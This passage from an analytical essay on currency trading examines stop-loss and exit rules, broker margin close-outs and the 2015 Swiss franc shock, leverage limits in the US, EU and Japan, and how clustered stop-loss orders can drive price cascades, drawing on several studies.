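| Short EUR/USD | 20 September, 2:03 | 20 September, 12:40 | $1,298 |
| Short GBP/USD | 20 September, 2:04 | 20 September, 12:39 | $967 |
| Short GBP/USD | 20 September, 2:04 | 20 September, 12:51 | $885 |
| Short EUR/USD | 20 September, 6:14 | 20 September, 12:51 | $587 |
| Long EUR/AUD | 20 September, 1:46 | 20 September, 12:51 | $304 |

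Six positions lost about $5,900 within 12 minutes, and four of them were bets that the dollar would rise. The program's design encourages this overlap, because when it decides to sell one currency pair, it becomes more likely to sell every pair that tends to move in the same direction. It opened three positions on the dollar at 2:03 and 2:04. The win-rate formula describes one trade at a time, but when a program holds several versions of one bet, the losses arrive together, and the account needs enough money to absorb them all.

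It is less clear what closed these six positions. Their losses range from $304 to $1,857, which doesn't look like the result of a rule that closes each position when its loss reaches a fixed share of the account. The program was buying euros again within minutes, so its signal on the dollar may have changed. The three emergency closings Avdeenko reports were all of short positions in EUR/AUD and AUD/USD.

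The emergency closing on 15 September lost 403 pips. By 20 September the euro had fallen back to 1.33118, and closing the larger position then would have lost 252 pips. By 26 September the euro was at 1.38460, and the loss would have been 787 pips, almost twice what the program lost. Whether the emergency closing looks like a good decision depends on the date used for comparison, so a single case is weak evidence of whether an exit rule is any good.

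### A stop that depends on time

Avdeenko blamed positions that sit idle until an abrupt move forces an emergency exit, so he proposed a stop-loss that depends on the time since entry. He left the time scale and the levels to be optimised for each currency pair, and he did not test the proposal.

The idea makes sense for a program like this one, which reads one-minute bars and holds many of its trades for a few minutes. The information that led it to sell euros on the morning of 12 September was probably worthless three days later, but the position was just as large. Once the forecast behind a position no longer holds, the position has no expected gain but still carries the full risk of a jump.

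If the program had limited losses to 100 pips on any position older than a day, the larger euro position would have lost about $1,580, provided the broker could fill the order at that level. Such a fill seems plausible, since the euro took more than three days to rise by 403 pips. The pound position of 12 August would have lost about $210 instead of gaining $90.51. A time-dependent stop therefore lowers the win rate and reduces the largest losses, but in a market without drift it does not change the average result. It offers little protection against a jump in the first minutes of a trade and none against slippage.

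Avdeenko also suggested adding a module that scans agency reports for terms such as "armed conflict" and "interest rate decline" and triggers an emergency exit. That might help with slow reactions to news, but a jump is often over before a program has processed the report.

### The claim about volatile markets

Avdeenko expected the financial system to suffer shocks worse than those of 2008, and argued that the best time for automated speculation is when markets are very volatile. His evidence is a test on artificial data, which he made by modulating ordinary price series with a periodic function and adding a random component. The program was more profitable and more stable on these series than on the originals.

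The design of the test seems to favour the program. A program with a near target and a stop 900 pips away does well whenever prices return to where they were, and a periodic function makes them do so repeatedly. The function makes prices swing more, but the test, as he describes it, includes nothing like the price jumps, widening spreads or simultaneous moves against the account in several currencies that occur in a crisis.

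His live results suggest the opposite. Net profit was about $13 per trade in the period with the emergency closings, compared with $41 in June and July. This is weak evidence, because there were few periods and the position sizes changed. But his own analysis of price series also gives reason for doubt, since he concludes that random models of the kind his program uses describe prices almost always, except near major crashes.

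### When a stop-loss helps and when it hurts

If exit levels cannot create an edge in a market without drift, a stop-loss can only improve the average result when prices have some pattern. The condition is easy to derive. Compare a program that leaves the market after a loss with one that stays in. They differ only when the stop triggers, so

benefit of the stop = p × (r − m)

Here p is the probability that the stop triggers, r is the return on the money outside the market for the rest of the period, and m is the position's expected return over the same time, given that it has just lost money. The stop helps if m is lower than r.

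In a random walk, past losses don't predict future returns, so m equals the position's usual expected return. If the strategy normally earns more than cash, each exit gives up some of that return, so the stop lowers the average return. If the strategy earns nothing, the stop costs only the extra spread.

When prices have momentum, losses tend to follow losses. Suppose each day's return has a correlation of ρ with the previous day's. After a day that was worse than average by L, the expected return is lower than usual by ρ × L. If ρ = 0.05 and EUR/USD falls 1%, that is about 6 pips. A stop that closes the position for a day saves those 6 pips on average, but the trader pays the spread to re-enter. If prices tend to reverse instead, with ρ = −0.05, the same stop loses about 6 pips on average, plus the spread.

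These are averages, and a trader with a leverage of 24 may have good reason to accept a slightly lower average result and use a stop to avoid losing the account. But the formula contradicts the common belief that stops improve returns in general. *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* (Li, Laryea and Ihlamur, 2026) cites Kaminski and Lo's *When do stop-loss rules stop losses?* (2014) among the research showing that the measured benefits of exit rules depend heavily on the market regime and the testing method.

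By this standard, the exits in Avdeenko's program don't fit its entries. It enters trades on the assumption that a trend will continue, so it should exit quickly when the trend turns against it. Its exits would suit a program that trades on prices coming back.

### A search over ten years of currency prices

One way to choose exit levels is to test thousands of combinations on past prices. Ivanov and Yan (2021), in *Constraint-Based Inference of Heuristics for Foreign Exchange Trade Model Optimization*, did this for EUR/USD, USD/JPY and EUR/JPY over ten years, with bars from one hour to one day. They used two simple entry rules. The continuation rule buys after a rising bar and sells after a falling one, and the reversal rule does the opposite. For each rule they tested 2,209 combinations of take-profit and stop-loss levels, each between 3 and 50 pips, with a fixed spread of 2 pips.

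The reversal rule performed far better, and in every case its best take-profit target was 3 pips, the smallest value allowed. In the seven most profitable cases, the stops were 9 to 28 pips away, three to nine times as far as the target. The best case, EUR/JPY on hourly bars with a stop of 14 pips, reportedly earned 432,192 pips in 56,078 trades, an average of 118 pips per day.

This result is impossible, because it averages 7.7 pips per trade and no trade could earn more than 3. Even if every trade had won, the total would have been about 168,000 pips. The discrepancy grows with bar length, reaching 31 pips per trade on daily bars with the same 3-pip target. The simulation may have credited trades with part of a bar's whole movement instead of closing them at the target, which would explain this pattern, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

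For comparison, a program with no skill, a target of 3 pips, a stop of 14 and a spread of 2 would win 71% of its trades but need to win 82% to break even. Over 56,078 trades it would lose about 112,000 pips. With such a small target, the spread takes up most of what the program could earn, and the spread does not stay fixed at 2 pips in an abrupt move.

The search does show what an optimiser tends to do. For the reversal rule it chose the nearest target and distant stops. For the continuation rule, only three of 18 cases were profitable, and in those it chose the most distant target, 50 pips, and stops of 3 to 6 pips. That fits the theory of the previous subsection, since reversal calls for patience with losses and momentum calls for cutting them. Given the faulty profit figures, I would not put much weight on the agreement. A larger worry is that an owner who ranks settings by past profit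 may end up with many small gains and rare large losses without having intended it, simply because the large losses were scarce in the data. (How much such searches overfit is a subject for the section on backtests.)

### Stops that follow volatility, and positions that go stale

A fixed distance in pips means different things in calm and turbulent markets. For a driftless rate that moves with a standard deviation of σ pips per day, the average time until it reaches either level is

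a × b / σ²

With target and stop both 50 pips away and σ at 80 pips, a trade lasts a little over nine hours on average. If volatility doubles, it lasts a quarter as long. The win rate is unchanged, but ordinary noise now triggers a stop that previously indicated a wrong forecast. The usual solution is to set both distances as multiples of recent volatility and reduce the position in proportion as they widen, so the amount at risk stays the same.

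Many traders measure volatility by the average true range (ATR), the average distance that prices cover within a bar, including any gap since the previous bar's close. In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested ATR-based exits and several other exit rules in a system where 10 to 20 AI agents propose trades and a shared layer applies the same exit rules to all of them. Their data come from cryptocurrencies, so their percentages don't carry over to currency pairs.

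They replayed more than 900 past trades under 8,960 combinations of exit settings. The existing settings had a stop-loss at 25%, closed half of a position after a 5% gain, and closed stale positions, those still open after 24 hours. The table compares these settings with the ones that had the highest Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns.

| | Existing settings | Best of 8,960 combinations | Best after adding ATR exits and a circuit breaker |
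|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | 25% | 10% | 10%, plus a stop at 1 × ATR |
| First partial profit | half the position at 5% | three quarters at 5% | three quarters at 10%, plus a target at 2 × ATR |
| Closing of stale positions | 24 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Gross profits divided by gross losses | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.38 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.419 | 0.525 | 0.653 |

The circuit breaker cut position sizes to a quarter after two losses in a row. Unlike the forex search, this search moved towards smaller losses. By chance alone, a price reaches +5% before −25% in 83% of cases, and before −10% in 67%. With a stop at one ATR and a target at two, it reaches the target first in 33% of cases. The better settings therefore lost much of the win rate that a distant stop gives by chance, and the results improved.

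The finding on stale positions is relevant to Avdeenko's proposal. The five best combinations all closed them after 48 hours, although the search also included 12, 24 and 72 hours. The existing limit was too short, perhaps because it cut off trades that were still developing. The right limit presumably depends on how far ahead the entry signal predicts, and it would be much shorter for a program that trades on one-minute bars.

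Li and colleagues describe their results as effectively in-sample because they selected and evaluated the settings on the same trades, which limits how far the numbers can be trusted. They also report that their breakdown by volatility gave implausible results, and they treat adaptation to volatility as an idea for future work, not a validated finding. The improvement from 0.525 to 0.653 was measured with both ATR exits and the circuit breaker in use, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

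Li and colleagues originally planned to tune the settings on the oldest 70% of the trades and test them on the newest 30%. The newest trades fell in the opening phase of the Iran war, and their Sharpe ratio was as low as −5 in some cases. The researchers then shuffled the trades before splitting them, so that the crisis would no longer dominate the test. They acknowledge that shuffling mixes market regimes and can make the results look more stable than live trading would be. The discarded test was more informative about how exit rules perform in an abrupt move.

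## Forced closing by the broker when margin runs out

The broker closes a losing position once the account's equity falls too low, however good the forecast behind the trade was. This margin close-out applies even if the trading program has no stop-loss, or sets one 900 pips away as Avdeenko's did.

### The move that triggers a close-out

Suppose an account has equity E and holds a position worth N. The broker requires a margin of m × N and closes the position when equity falls to a share c of that margin. After an adverse move of x, equity is E − N·x. The broker therefore acts when E − N·x = c·m·N, which gives

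x = E/N − c·m

The term E/N is one divided by the leverage. Under ESMA's terms for major currency pairs, m is 1/30 and c is 50%, so c·m is 1.67%. An account with $1,000 then has these limits:

| Position | Leverage | Adverse move at close-out | Loss at that point | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 30 | 1.67% | $500 | $500 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 8.33% | $833 | $167 |

The money left equals c·m·N, or 1.67% of the position. With EUR/USD at 1.20, it covers slippage of about 200 pips from the trigger, and any more slippage than that leaves the client in debt. At a leverage limit of 400:1, which some brokers offer, it covers only 15 pips.

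A jump of 29%, the size of the euro's fall against the franc in January 2015, goes far past both triggers. It takes $2,900 from the $10,000 position, so the account loses its $1,000 and owes another $1,900. The $30,000 position loses $8,700 and leaves a debt of $7,700. In general,

debt = N × jump − E

and only an account with a leverage below about 3.4 would have come through this jump without debt. (The loss also arises in francs, which rose against the dollar too, so a dollar account would have owed somewhat more.)

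### Closing a position whose forecast was right

A program may predict correctly that a rate will be higher in a month and still lose money, because the rate can first fall to the close-out level. In a random walk without drift, a rate that has fallen by x is equally likely to rise or fall from there, so the chance that it falls by x and then ends above the entry price equals the chance that it ends more than 2x below the entry price. The table applies this standard result to a rate whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.7%, Osler's figure for dollar-yen.

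| Position on $1,000 | Holding period | Chance of a close-out | Chance of a close-out if the rate ends above entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 20 trading days | 59% | 29% |
| $30,000 | 250 trading days | 88% | 76% |
| $10,000 | 20 trading days | 0.8% | almost zero |
| $10,000 | 250 trading days | 45% | 13% |

At full leverage, then, a buyer who is right about the month's direction still loses the position 29% of the time. The bell curve understates how often large moves happen, so the small probabilities in the table are too low. Avdeenko's pound trade of 12 August 2011 recovered after a 2.3% move against it, but a broker would have closed it in an account using all of its 30:1 leverage.

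A widening spread makes this worse because it lowers equity even if the midpoint between bid and ask doesn't move. If the EUR/USD spread goes from 2 pips to 100, a long position loses 49 pips, about a quarter of the room that the $30,000 position has. A program that is long and short the same pair at once has no exposure to the rate, but it loses the whole 98 pips. In Euromoney's interview *FXCM CEO reveals next steps post-SNB disaster*, Drew Niv, the chief executive of the broker FXCM, said that EUR/CHF spreads reached 3,000 pips on 15 January 2015.

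Positions also share one margin, because ESMA's close-out rule applies to the account as a whole. Suppose an account with $5,000 is short $30,000 each in euros, pounds and Swiss francs against the dollar. Any one of these positions alone could withstand a move of 15%, but if the dollar falls against all three currencies together, the broker has to act after 3.89%. If it closes one position, the other two can withstand a further 0.83%, and the last one another 1.67% after that. The rule does not fix which position the broker closes first, so it may close one that is making money.

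### Programs that add to losing positions

Some programs respond to a loss by enlarging the position. A grid program opens further trades in the same direction at set price intervals and closes them all when their combined profit reaches a target. Buying more at lower prices brings its average entry price closer to the market price, so a partial rebound is enough for a profit. A martingale program does the same but increases the size of each new trade, usually doubling it.

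*Grid Trading System Robot (GTSbot)* (Rundo, Trenta and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid program for EUR/USD. A small neural network forecasts the next one-minute closing price, and the program buys if the forecast points to an accelerating rise or sells if it points to an accelerating fall. Each new trade must be at least 15 minutes and 2 pips away from every open trade in the same direction. The program holds up to 13 trades. It has no stop-loss because its designers reasoned that the grid compensates for trades opened in the wrong direction.

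The simulated account has $30,000 and a leverage limit of 400:1, and each trade is one lot. At a rate of 1.20, thirteen lots are worth $1.56 million, or 52 times the account, and every pip is worth $130. Suppose the program has bought all thirteen, 2 pips apart, in a falling market. A broker that closes positions when equity falls to half the required margin will do so when the euro is about 228 pips (1.9%) below the first purchase. By then the account has lost $28,050, and the remaining $1,950 covers 15 pips of slippage. This is the worst case, because the program may start selling when its forecast turns, but it takes only three hours to build such a position. With ESMA's margin of 3.33%, the same account could open at most seven lots.

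Rundo and colleagues report a return of 94% with a maximum drawdown of 11.25%. When they allowed trades 5 minutes and half a pip apart, the drawdown rose to 39% in one run and 65% in another. The 11.25% figure is weak evidence of safety. Each test used a different day and part of the day, so the tests may not include a decline that lasts a week. Their drawdown formula also uses the account balance, which leaves out floating losses (losses on trades that are still open). Taken literally, the formula would show no drawdown for a program that closes trades only at a profit, so the reported figure probably includes some floating losses, though it isn't clear how many.

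Martingale losses grow faster. The next table shows a program that buys 0.1 lots of EUR/USD and doubles the order after every 50-pip fall. A lot is worth about $120,000.

| Fall so far (pips) | New order (lots) | Total position (lots) | Floating loss | Cost of the next 50 pips | Margin at 3.33% | Margin at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $0 | $50 | $400 | $30 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | $50 | $150 | $1,200 | $90 |
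| 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 | $200 | $350 | $2,800 | $210 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.5 | $550 | $750 | $6,000 | $450 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 3.1 | $1,300 | $1,550 | $12,400 | $930 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 6.3 | $2,850 | $3,150 | $25,200 | $1,890 |

After a fall of 200 pips, the position has grown to 31 times its initial size. A rebound of 42 pips would recover the whole $1,300 loss, and a further fall of 50 pips would more than double the loss.

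A low margin requirement makes the doubling possible. In a $5,000 account with a margin of 0.25%, the program can place all six orders. The broker closes everything after the price falls another 19 pips, 269 pips below the first purchase. With a margin of 3.33%, the broker refuses the fourth order because the account has $4,450 and the four positions would require $6,000. The program holds 0.7 of a lot and can withstand a fall of about 586 pips from the first purchase.

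The win rate from the previous section also applies here. If the low-margin program makes $50 on each winning sequence of trades and loses $4,055 in a close-out, it would win about 98.8% of its sequences by chance alone.

### What the franc did to accounts and brokers

FXCM was the largest retail currency broker in the United States when the Swiss National Bank gave up its minimum exchange rate. It announced the same day that clients owed it about $225 million, according to InvestmentNews' *U.S. retail foreign-exchange brokers cracking under Swiss shock* (2015). That averages nearly $1,000 for each of its 230,579 retail customers, though only those who had bet against the franc could have owed it anything.

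The close-out system ran throughout. Niv told Euromoney that the software valued accounts in real time and automatically liquidated positions when an account breached its margin requirement. Liquidation took much longer than usual because the banks were not quoting prices, and most clients got out between 1.02 and 1.04 francs per euro. A client who had bought near 1.20 would have lost about 14% of the position. With $1,000 in the account, that client would have owed about $13,200 at a leverage of 100, $6,100 at 50 and $3,250 at 30.

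These figures suggest that a leverage limit of 30:1 would have cut debts by about three quarters for clients who were using 100:1, though Niv is right that no common limit would have prevented debts altogether. He called the leverage debate "somewhat irrelevant" because the industry would have taken a large hit even with lower leverage.

FXCM ended up in debt because it passed every client trade on to a bank, so a client's loss was money that FXCM owed the bank. In the example of the $1,000 account with a $10,000 position, a 29% jump leaves the broker owing the bank $2,900. It collects $1,000 from the client and has to find the other $1,900 itself. A market maker, a broker that takes the other side of its clients' trades without passing them on, collects the same $1,000 and owes nothing. It makes $1,900 less profit than it would if the client could pay in full.

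Finberg (2015), in *Did Banks 'Bucketshop' Retail Forex Brokers?*, found that the largest losses fell on brokers that passed trades on, including FXCM and Interactive Brokers, which each lost more than $100 million. Market makers such as GAIN Capital and Plus500 reported profits. Many brokers had more than 90% of their clients betting against the franc, and a market maker could still lose money if the few winners gained more than the losers had in their accounts. In Finberg's example, the losing clients lose $10 million but have only $500,000, while the winners gain $750,000, which leaves the broker $250,000 short. Some market makers had also hedged part of their clients' bets in the market, and on that part they were as exposed as FXCM. IG, CMC Markets and OANDA all lost money.

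Brokers that passed trades on to banks also depended on the prices the banks chose to give them. According to Finberg, Barclays filled sell orders from at least two brokers at 0.065 francs per euro, while the lowest price on EBS at the time was 0.85. On 100,000 euros bought at 1.20, the loss would be 113,500 francs at the Barclays price, compared with 35,000 at the EBS low. Barclays and other banks later improved some of these prices, but often to levels still below the EBS low.

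FXCM had a $250 million credit line but couldn't draw on it, because the contract didn't allow this if the company's situation had materially worsened. It borrowed $300 million from the investment company Leucadia to meet its capital requirements. Afterwards it dropped seven currencies, including the Danish krone and the Hong Kong dollar, and raised margin requirements on others that governments manage.

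The British broker Alpari UK became insolvent, Fortune reported the next day. The New Zealand broker Global Brokers NZ closed, along with its affiliate Excel Markets. Most of Global Brokers' clients with franc positions had lost far more than they had in their accounts, and the firm had to cover the difference. The Swiss bank Swissquote set aside 25 million francs for its clients' negative balances.

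In its 2010 rules for retail brokers, the US futures regulator pointed to market makers' conflict of interest, since they gain when their customers lose. FXCM had introduced a model that passed trades on in 2007 to avoid the same conflict. This removed the conflict in ordinary markets but left the broker with its clients' unpaid losses in an extreme one.

### Margin rules in Europe, the United States and Japan

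US regulators limited leverage well before the franc event. In January 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed that customers deposit at least 10% of a position's value, which would have capped leverage at 10:1. It received more than 9,100 comments on its proposals for the retail currency market, and a large majority of those that addressed the deposit requirement opposed it. Traders wrote that the limit would drive business offshore and keep small traders from making money. The final rule, *Regulation of Off-Exchange Retail Foreign Exchange Transactions and Intermediaries* (2010), set the minimum deposit at 2% for major currency pairs and 5% for others, or leverage of 50:1 and 20:1. The National Futures Association decides which currencies count as major and must review the deposits at least once a year. Brokers had to comply from 18 October 2010. FXCM's client agreements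 still made customers liable for negative balances in 2015, which is why customers owed the broker money after the franc event.

Japan limits private currency traders to 25:1 leverage, which means a margin of 4%. Finance Magnates reported that changes to maximum leverage in Japan and the United States substantially affected brokers in both countries.

In the European Union, ESMA's measures took effect on 1 August 2018. Besides the margin and close-out terms, ESMA limited a client's total liability to the money in the trading account, a rule known as negative balance protection. It also banned bonuses for trading and made brokers publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lose money. In earlier national studies, that figure ranged from 74% to 89%. The measures were temporary, and ESMA renewed them in November 2018 for another three months. National regulators then adopted permanent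 versions. Germany's BaFin issued its *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019) on 23 July 2019, and France's AMF followed on 1 August.

In *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made nearly the same terms permanent from 1 August 2019. It clarified that the 50% close-out level is a minimum. A broker may close positions earlier, for example when equity falls to 70% of the margin, if it has made its terms clear to the client. It may also raise the margin on open positions with reasonable notice. A program that relies on the legal minimum can therefore miscalculate its close-out level, which can also change while it holds a position.

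ESMA put the franc in the same category as the euro and the dollar only three years after the 2015 jump, so a client with $1,000 may still hold $30,000 of EUR/CHF. If the 29% jump happened again, the client would lose $1,000 and the broker would lose the other $7,700 because of negative balance protection. A broker that had passed the trade on to a bank would be in FXCM's position, but without FXCM's right to collect from clients. The FCA said its supervision would include how firms manage this risk.

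The FCA's estimates suggest that client debts are a small part of the problem in a typical year. It expected negative balance protection to save British clients £6 million a year and the leverage limits to save them between £259 million and £443 million. As evidence, it cited a £77 million fall in client losses in the first three months of ESMA's measures. Brokers replied that the percentage of losing accounts hadn't changed and that clients would move to offshore firms with higher leverage limits. The FCA accepted that some may have moved. Individuals who run martingale programs have an obvious reason to move to firms with higher limits.

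### What the American limit did to traders' losses

The US limit created a natural experiment, because European brokers could still offer any leverage they liked. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compares 1,193 American traders with 1,479 Europeans from May 2010 to April 2011. The data came from a social network that read members' trading records directly from their brokers, so traders couldn't hide their losses. The two groups were alike in age, experience and trading style, and their daily results had moved closely together before the limit. The Europeans' results therefore show what would probably have happened to the Americans without the limit.

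The table gives average monthly returns, after trading costs.

| | Before the limit | After the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American trader | −17% | −10% | +7 points |
| Average European trader | −15% | −12% | +3 points |
| Gap between the fifth of Americans with the most leverage and the fifth with the least | 41 points | 18 points | −23 points |

Before the leverage limit, the fifth of American traders with the most leverage lost 44% a month, while those with the least lost 3%. After the limit, this gap narrowed by about 18 points more than the same gap among European traders, which narrowed by about 6. The limit therefore removed roughly 40% of the heaviest users' losses. Trading volume fell by 23%. The announcement of the plan in January 2010 had no measurable effect on trading or returns, although Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year peak that week.

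Lower trading costs, rather than less forced closing, are probably the main reason for the improvement. Heimer and Simsek estimate that trading costs explain about 60% of the high-leverage group's losses, if a trade costs 2 pips. Without those costs, the group would have lost 17% a month instead of 44%. The spread applies to the whole position, so at a leverage of 50, a cost of 0.02% of the position is 1% of the account, and 27 such trades in a month cost 27% of it. These costs also add up for an automated program that trades many times a day.

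The study is limited evidence of how automated programs behave in a crisis. It did not separate automated from manual trading, its data include no jump like the one in 2015, and the drop in volume had become relatively small by February 2011. Brokers were also worse off. Their capital above the legal minimum fell by about 25%, and only four of some 25 US retail currency brokers were left several years later. The limit did not widen spreads.

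### Would the positions have recovered?

Some commenters argued to the CFTC that a larger deposit exposes customers to more risk. The close-out formula shows when this is true. The table applies a 50% close-out level to a $1,000 account at several margin rates.

| Margin rate | Example | Largest possible position | Close-out move at that size | Close-out move for a $10,000 position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
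| 0.25% | the grid program's simulated account | $400,000 | 0.125% | 9.88% |
| 2% | United States | $50,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 3.33% | European Union, Britain | $30,000 | 1.67% | 8.33% |
| 4% | Japan | $25,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | the CFTC's first proposal | $10,000 | 5% | 5% |

For a trader who would hold $10,000 in any case, raising the margin rate from 2% to 3.33% brings the close-out only slightly nearer, from an adverse price move of 9% to one of 8.33%, though some of the positions it closes would have recovered. A trader who always takes the largest position allowed gets two thirds more room before the close-out.

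Heimer and Imas's *Doing Less with More* provides evidence on whether recoveries are worth waiting for, using about 270,000 trades by 1,000 traders in the three months around the same US limit. Traders are known to sell winners quickly and hold on to losers, and borrowed money lets them open new positions without closing old ones. When the limit forced them to choose, they realised losses sooner, took gains at the same rate as before, and did better by 0.019 percent per trade. The improvement was nearly twice as large among those who had used leverage of at least 50. In a laboratory experiment with six artificial assets, participants who could borrow also ended up with less money than those who couldn't. The published version, *Biased by Choice* (2022), confirms the result in two experimental settings.

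So the average losing position was not worth keeping, at least for these traders. But they closed most of these positions themselves, when they chose to and in a working market. A broker that closes positions during a jump gets much worse prices, and the study doesn't measure that cost. The benefit also appeared only where traders closed positions by hand, not where they had set the exit price in advance. A program with a working stop-loss already takes its losses early and would gain little. A grid program without one keeps its losing positions and adds to them, and the margin rate may be the only limit on how much it can add.

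## How automatic closing orders push the price further

When a broker closes a losing long position in euros, it sells into a market that is already falling. The sale pushes the price down a little more, which may trigger another account's stop-loss or margin close-out. If enough of these orders are clustered at nearby prices, each batch of closings triggers the next, causing a price cascade.

Stop-losses and close-outs always push the price further in the direction it is already moving, because they add selling to a fall and buying to a rise. Take-profit orders slow the move. For example, a trader who bought euros at 1.1900 and has a take-profit order at 1.2000 sells into a rise. The effect at a given price level therefore depends on which kind of order outweighs the other there.

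A bank knows the orders its own customers have left with it, but nobody sees the orders of the whole market. Osler draws on theories of the 1987 stock market crash in which this ignorance makes a cascade worse. In these theories, bargain hunters would buy if everyone knew that a burst of selling came from stop-losses. Since traders can't tell, some assume that the sellers have information they lack, and sell too.

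### Where the orders wait

Osler obtained the complete order book of the Royal Bank of Scotland, a large currency dealer, for 1 August 1999 to 11 April 2000. It contains 9,655 stop-loss and take-profit orders in dollar-yen, dollar-pound and euro-dollar, worth more than $55 billion. Almost 10% of them were set at a rate ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen. If traders picked the last two digits at random, only 1% would be.

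The two kinds of order cluster at different prices. The table shows the percentage of executed orders, by value, at or near a round number. If orders were spread evenly, each ten-pip range would contain 10% of their value.

| Last two digits of the rate | Stop-loss buy | Stop-loss sell | Take-profit buy | Take-profit sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| 90–99 (just below 00) | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
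| 01–10 (just above 00) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| 40–49 (just below 50) | 6.3 | 16.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 51–60 (just above 50) | 18.1 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

Take-profit orders cluster exactly at rates ending in 00, while stop-loss orders tend to sit just beyond round numbers. A rising rate therefore reaches take-profit sell orders at the round number and, if it gets through them, triggers stop-loss buy orders just above it. The stop-loss pattern is clearest around rates ending in 50. Stop-loss sell orders just below 00 are no more common than they would be if orders were spread evenly, though they are twice as common as those just above 00.

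In *Currency Orders and Exchange-Rate Dynamics*, Osler (2001) connects the pattern with two old rules of chart reading: trends tend to reverse at round numbers, and they speed up after crossing one. A trader who believes this takes profits at the round number and places the stop a few pips past it, for example at 1.6605 rather than 1.6600. If enough traders do this, their orders help make both rules true.

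Stop-loss and take-profit orders differ most when they are large. Among orders of $50 million or more, 62% of the stop-loss value lay within about ten pips of a 00 level, compared with 28% of the take-profit value. The biggest stop-loss was for almost $450 million and the biggest take-profit for less than $200 million. Stop-losses of $50 million or more also lay further from the market, on average 4.25% away compared with 2.25% for take-profits of that size. By the time a currency has moved 3% or 4%, it has therefore triggered many of the large take-profits that slow a move, but many of the large stop-losses that speed it up are still ahead.

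### What exchange rates do after crossing a round number

To test whether these clusters move prices, Osler returned to the 1996–1998 quotes in which she had found fat tails, this time using minute-by-minute data from New York trading hours. The order book covers a later period, so the test assumes that traders placed their orders in much the same way in both periods.

Osler's test begins whenever a rate comes within 0.01% of a number ending in 00 or 50. If the rate is beyond the number 15 minutes later, she counts a crossing, and otherwise a reversal. She measured the average move after a crossing and the share of reversals, then did the same for 10,000 sets of 30 arbitrary numbers. This bootstrap test takes its benchmark from the data instead of assuming a bell curve. She repeated the comparison in 58 separate periods of ten trading days. If round numbers had no special effect, they would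 beat the arbitrary ones in about half of the periods.

| | Dollar-mark | Dollar-yen | Dollar-pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move in the 15 minutes after crossing a round number | 0.061% | 0.069% | 0.049% |
| The same for arbitrary numbers | 0.054% | 0.060% | 0.046% |
| Periods in which round numbers had the larger move | 51 of 58 | 33 of 57 | 36 of 58 |
| Share of reversals at round numbers | 59.3% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
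| The same for arbitrary numbers | 54.8% | 57.3% | 56.6% |

Exchange rates moved 7% to 15% further after crossing round numbers than after crossing other levels. The paper reports this difference as highly significant for all three pairs, but its yen figures are inconsistent. A fair coin gives 33 or more heads in 57 tosses about 14% of the time, while the paper reports a probability near zero, so either the count or the probability is probably a misprint. This doesn't affect the result for the mark, which is solid.

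Faster moves show that stop-losses can prolong a trend, but not that one batch triggers the next. To test for that, Osler compared stop-losses with take-profits, which can't trigger each other. If stop-losses sometimes do, the price response to them should be larger and last longer. After 15 minutes, it was larger by 0.008% to 0.013% in all three currency pairs. The extra movement linked to stop-losses after a crossing stayed significant for an hour in every pair, and for two hours only in dollar-mark. The extra reversals linked to take-profits had faded within 30 minutes.

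These average effects are tiny. At 120 yen to the dollar, an extra move of 0.009% is about one pip, less than the spread most private traders pay. But individual cascades could be much larger. Rates crossed round numbers about five times a day, and market participants told Osler that noticeable cascades happen at most once a week. If one crossing in 25 sets off a cascade and the other 24 add no extra move, the average yen cascade would add about 0.23%, or 27 pips, within a quarter of an hour.

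In the New York afternoon, when trading is thinner, the extra move after a crossing was nearly twice as large as in the morning for the yen and nearly three times as large for the pound. Osler also checked whether central banks could explain the pattern. To cause it, they would have had to trade against the trend at each round number and with it a few pips later, which no intervention policy calls for. Excluding the eight months with actual or rumoured intervention in the yen barely changed the yen results.

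She cautions that the statistics can't prove that the orders moved the rates, and that she had too few large executed stop-losses to observe a cascade directly. She also writes that many large moves have nothing to do with stop-losses, and that other factors usually contribute even when stop-losses play a part.

### When a cascade feeds itself

Bainier, Fyon and colleagues (2026), in *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback*, give a condition for a cascade that keeps itself going. Their model is about stocks, but nothing in it is specific to them. Let d be how far the price has fallen below its recent average, Φ(d) the volume of stop-losses that a fall of d triggers, and λ the price impact, meaning how far the price drops for each unit sold. Forced selling then lowers the price by λΦ(d). If the price falls by one more step, Φ′(d) more orders trigger, and they lower the price by λΦ′(d).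 The market is fragile when

λ × Φ′(d) > 1

that is, when price impact times the density of stop-losses at that level exceeds one. Below one, each round of selling is smaller than the last and the fall dies out. Above one, each round is larger.

Suppose EUR/USD is at 1.2000, and there are €50 million of stop-loss orders between that price and 1.1990, or €5 million per pip. There is another such cluster every 50 pips further down. Someone sells €20 million.

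| Price impact (pips per €1 million) | Impact × density | Fall from the sale alone | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 pip | 1.3 pips |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 pips | 21 pips |
| 1 | 5 | 20 pips | no end while the clusters last |

In the first row, the stop-losses amplify the fall by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about a third. In the second, dealers have pulled back and the same sale sets off the whole cluster, which adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 pips. The orders then run out and the cascade stops well short of the next cluster at 1.1950. In the third row, each cluster adds 50 pips, just enough to set off all of the next one. The stop-losses are the same in all three rows, but the price impact differs, and dealers can change it within seconds by cancelling their quotes.

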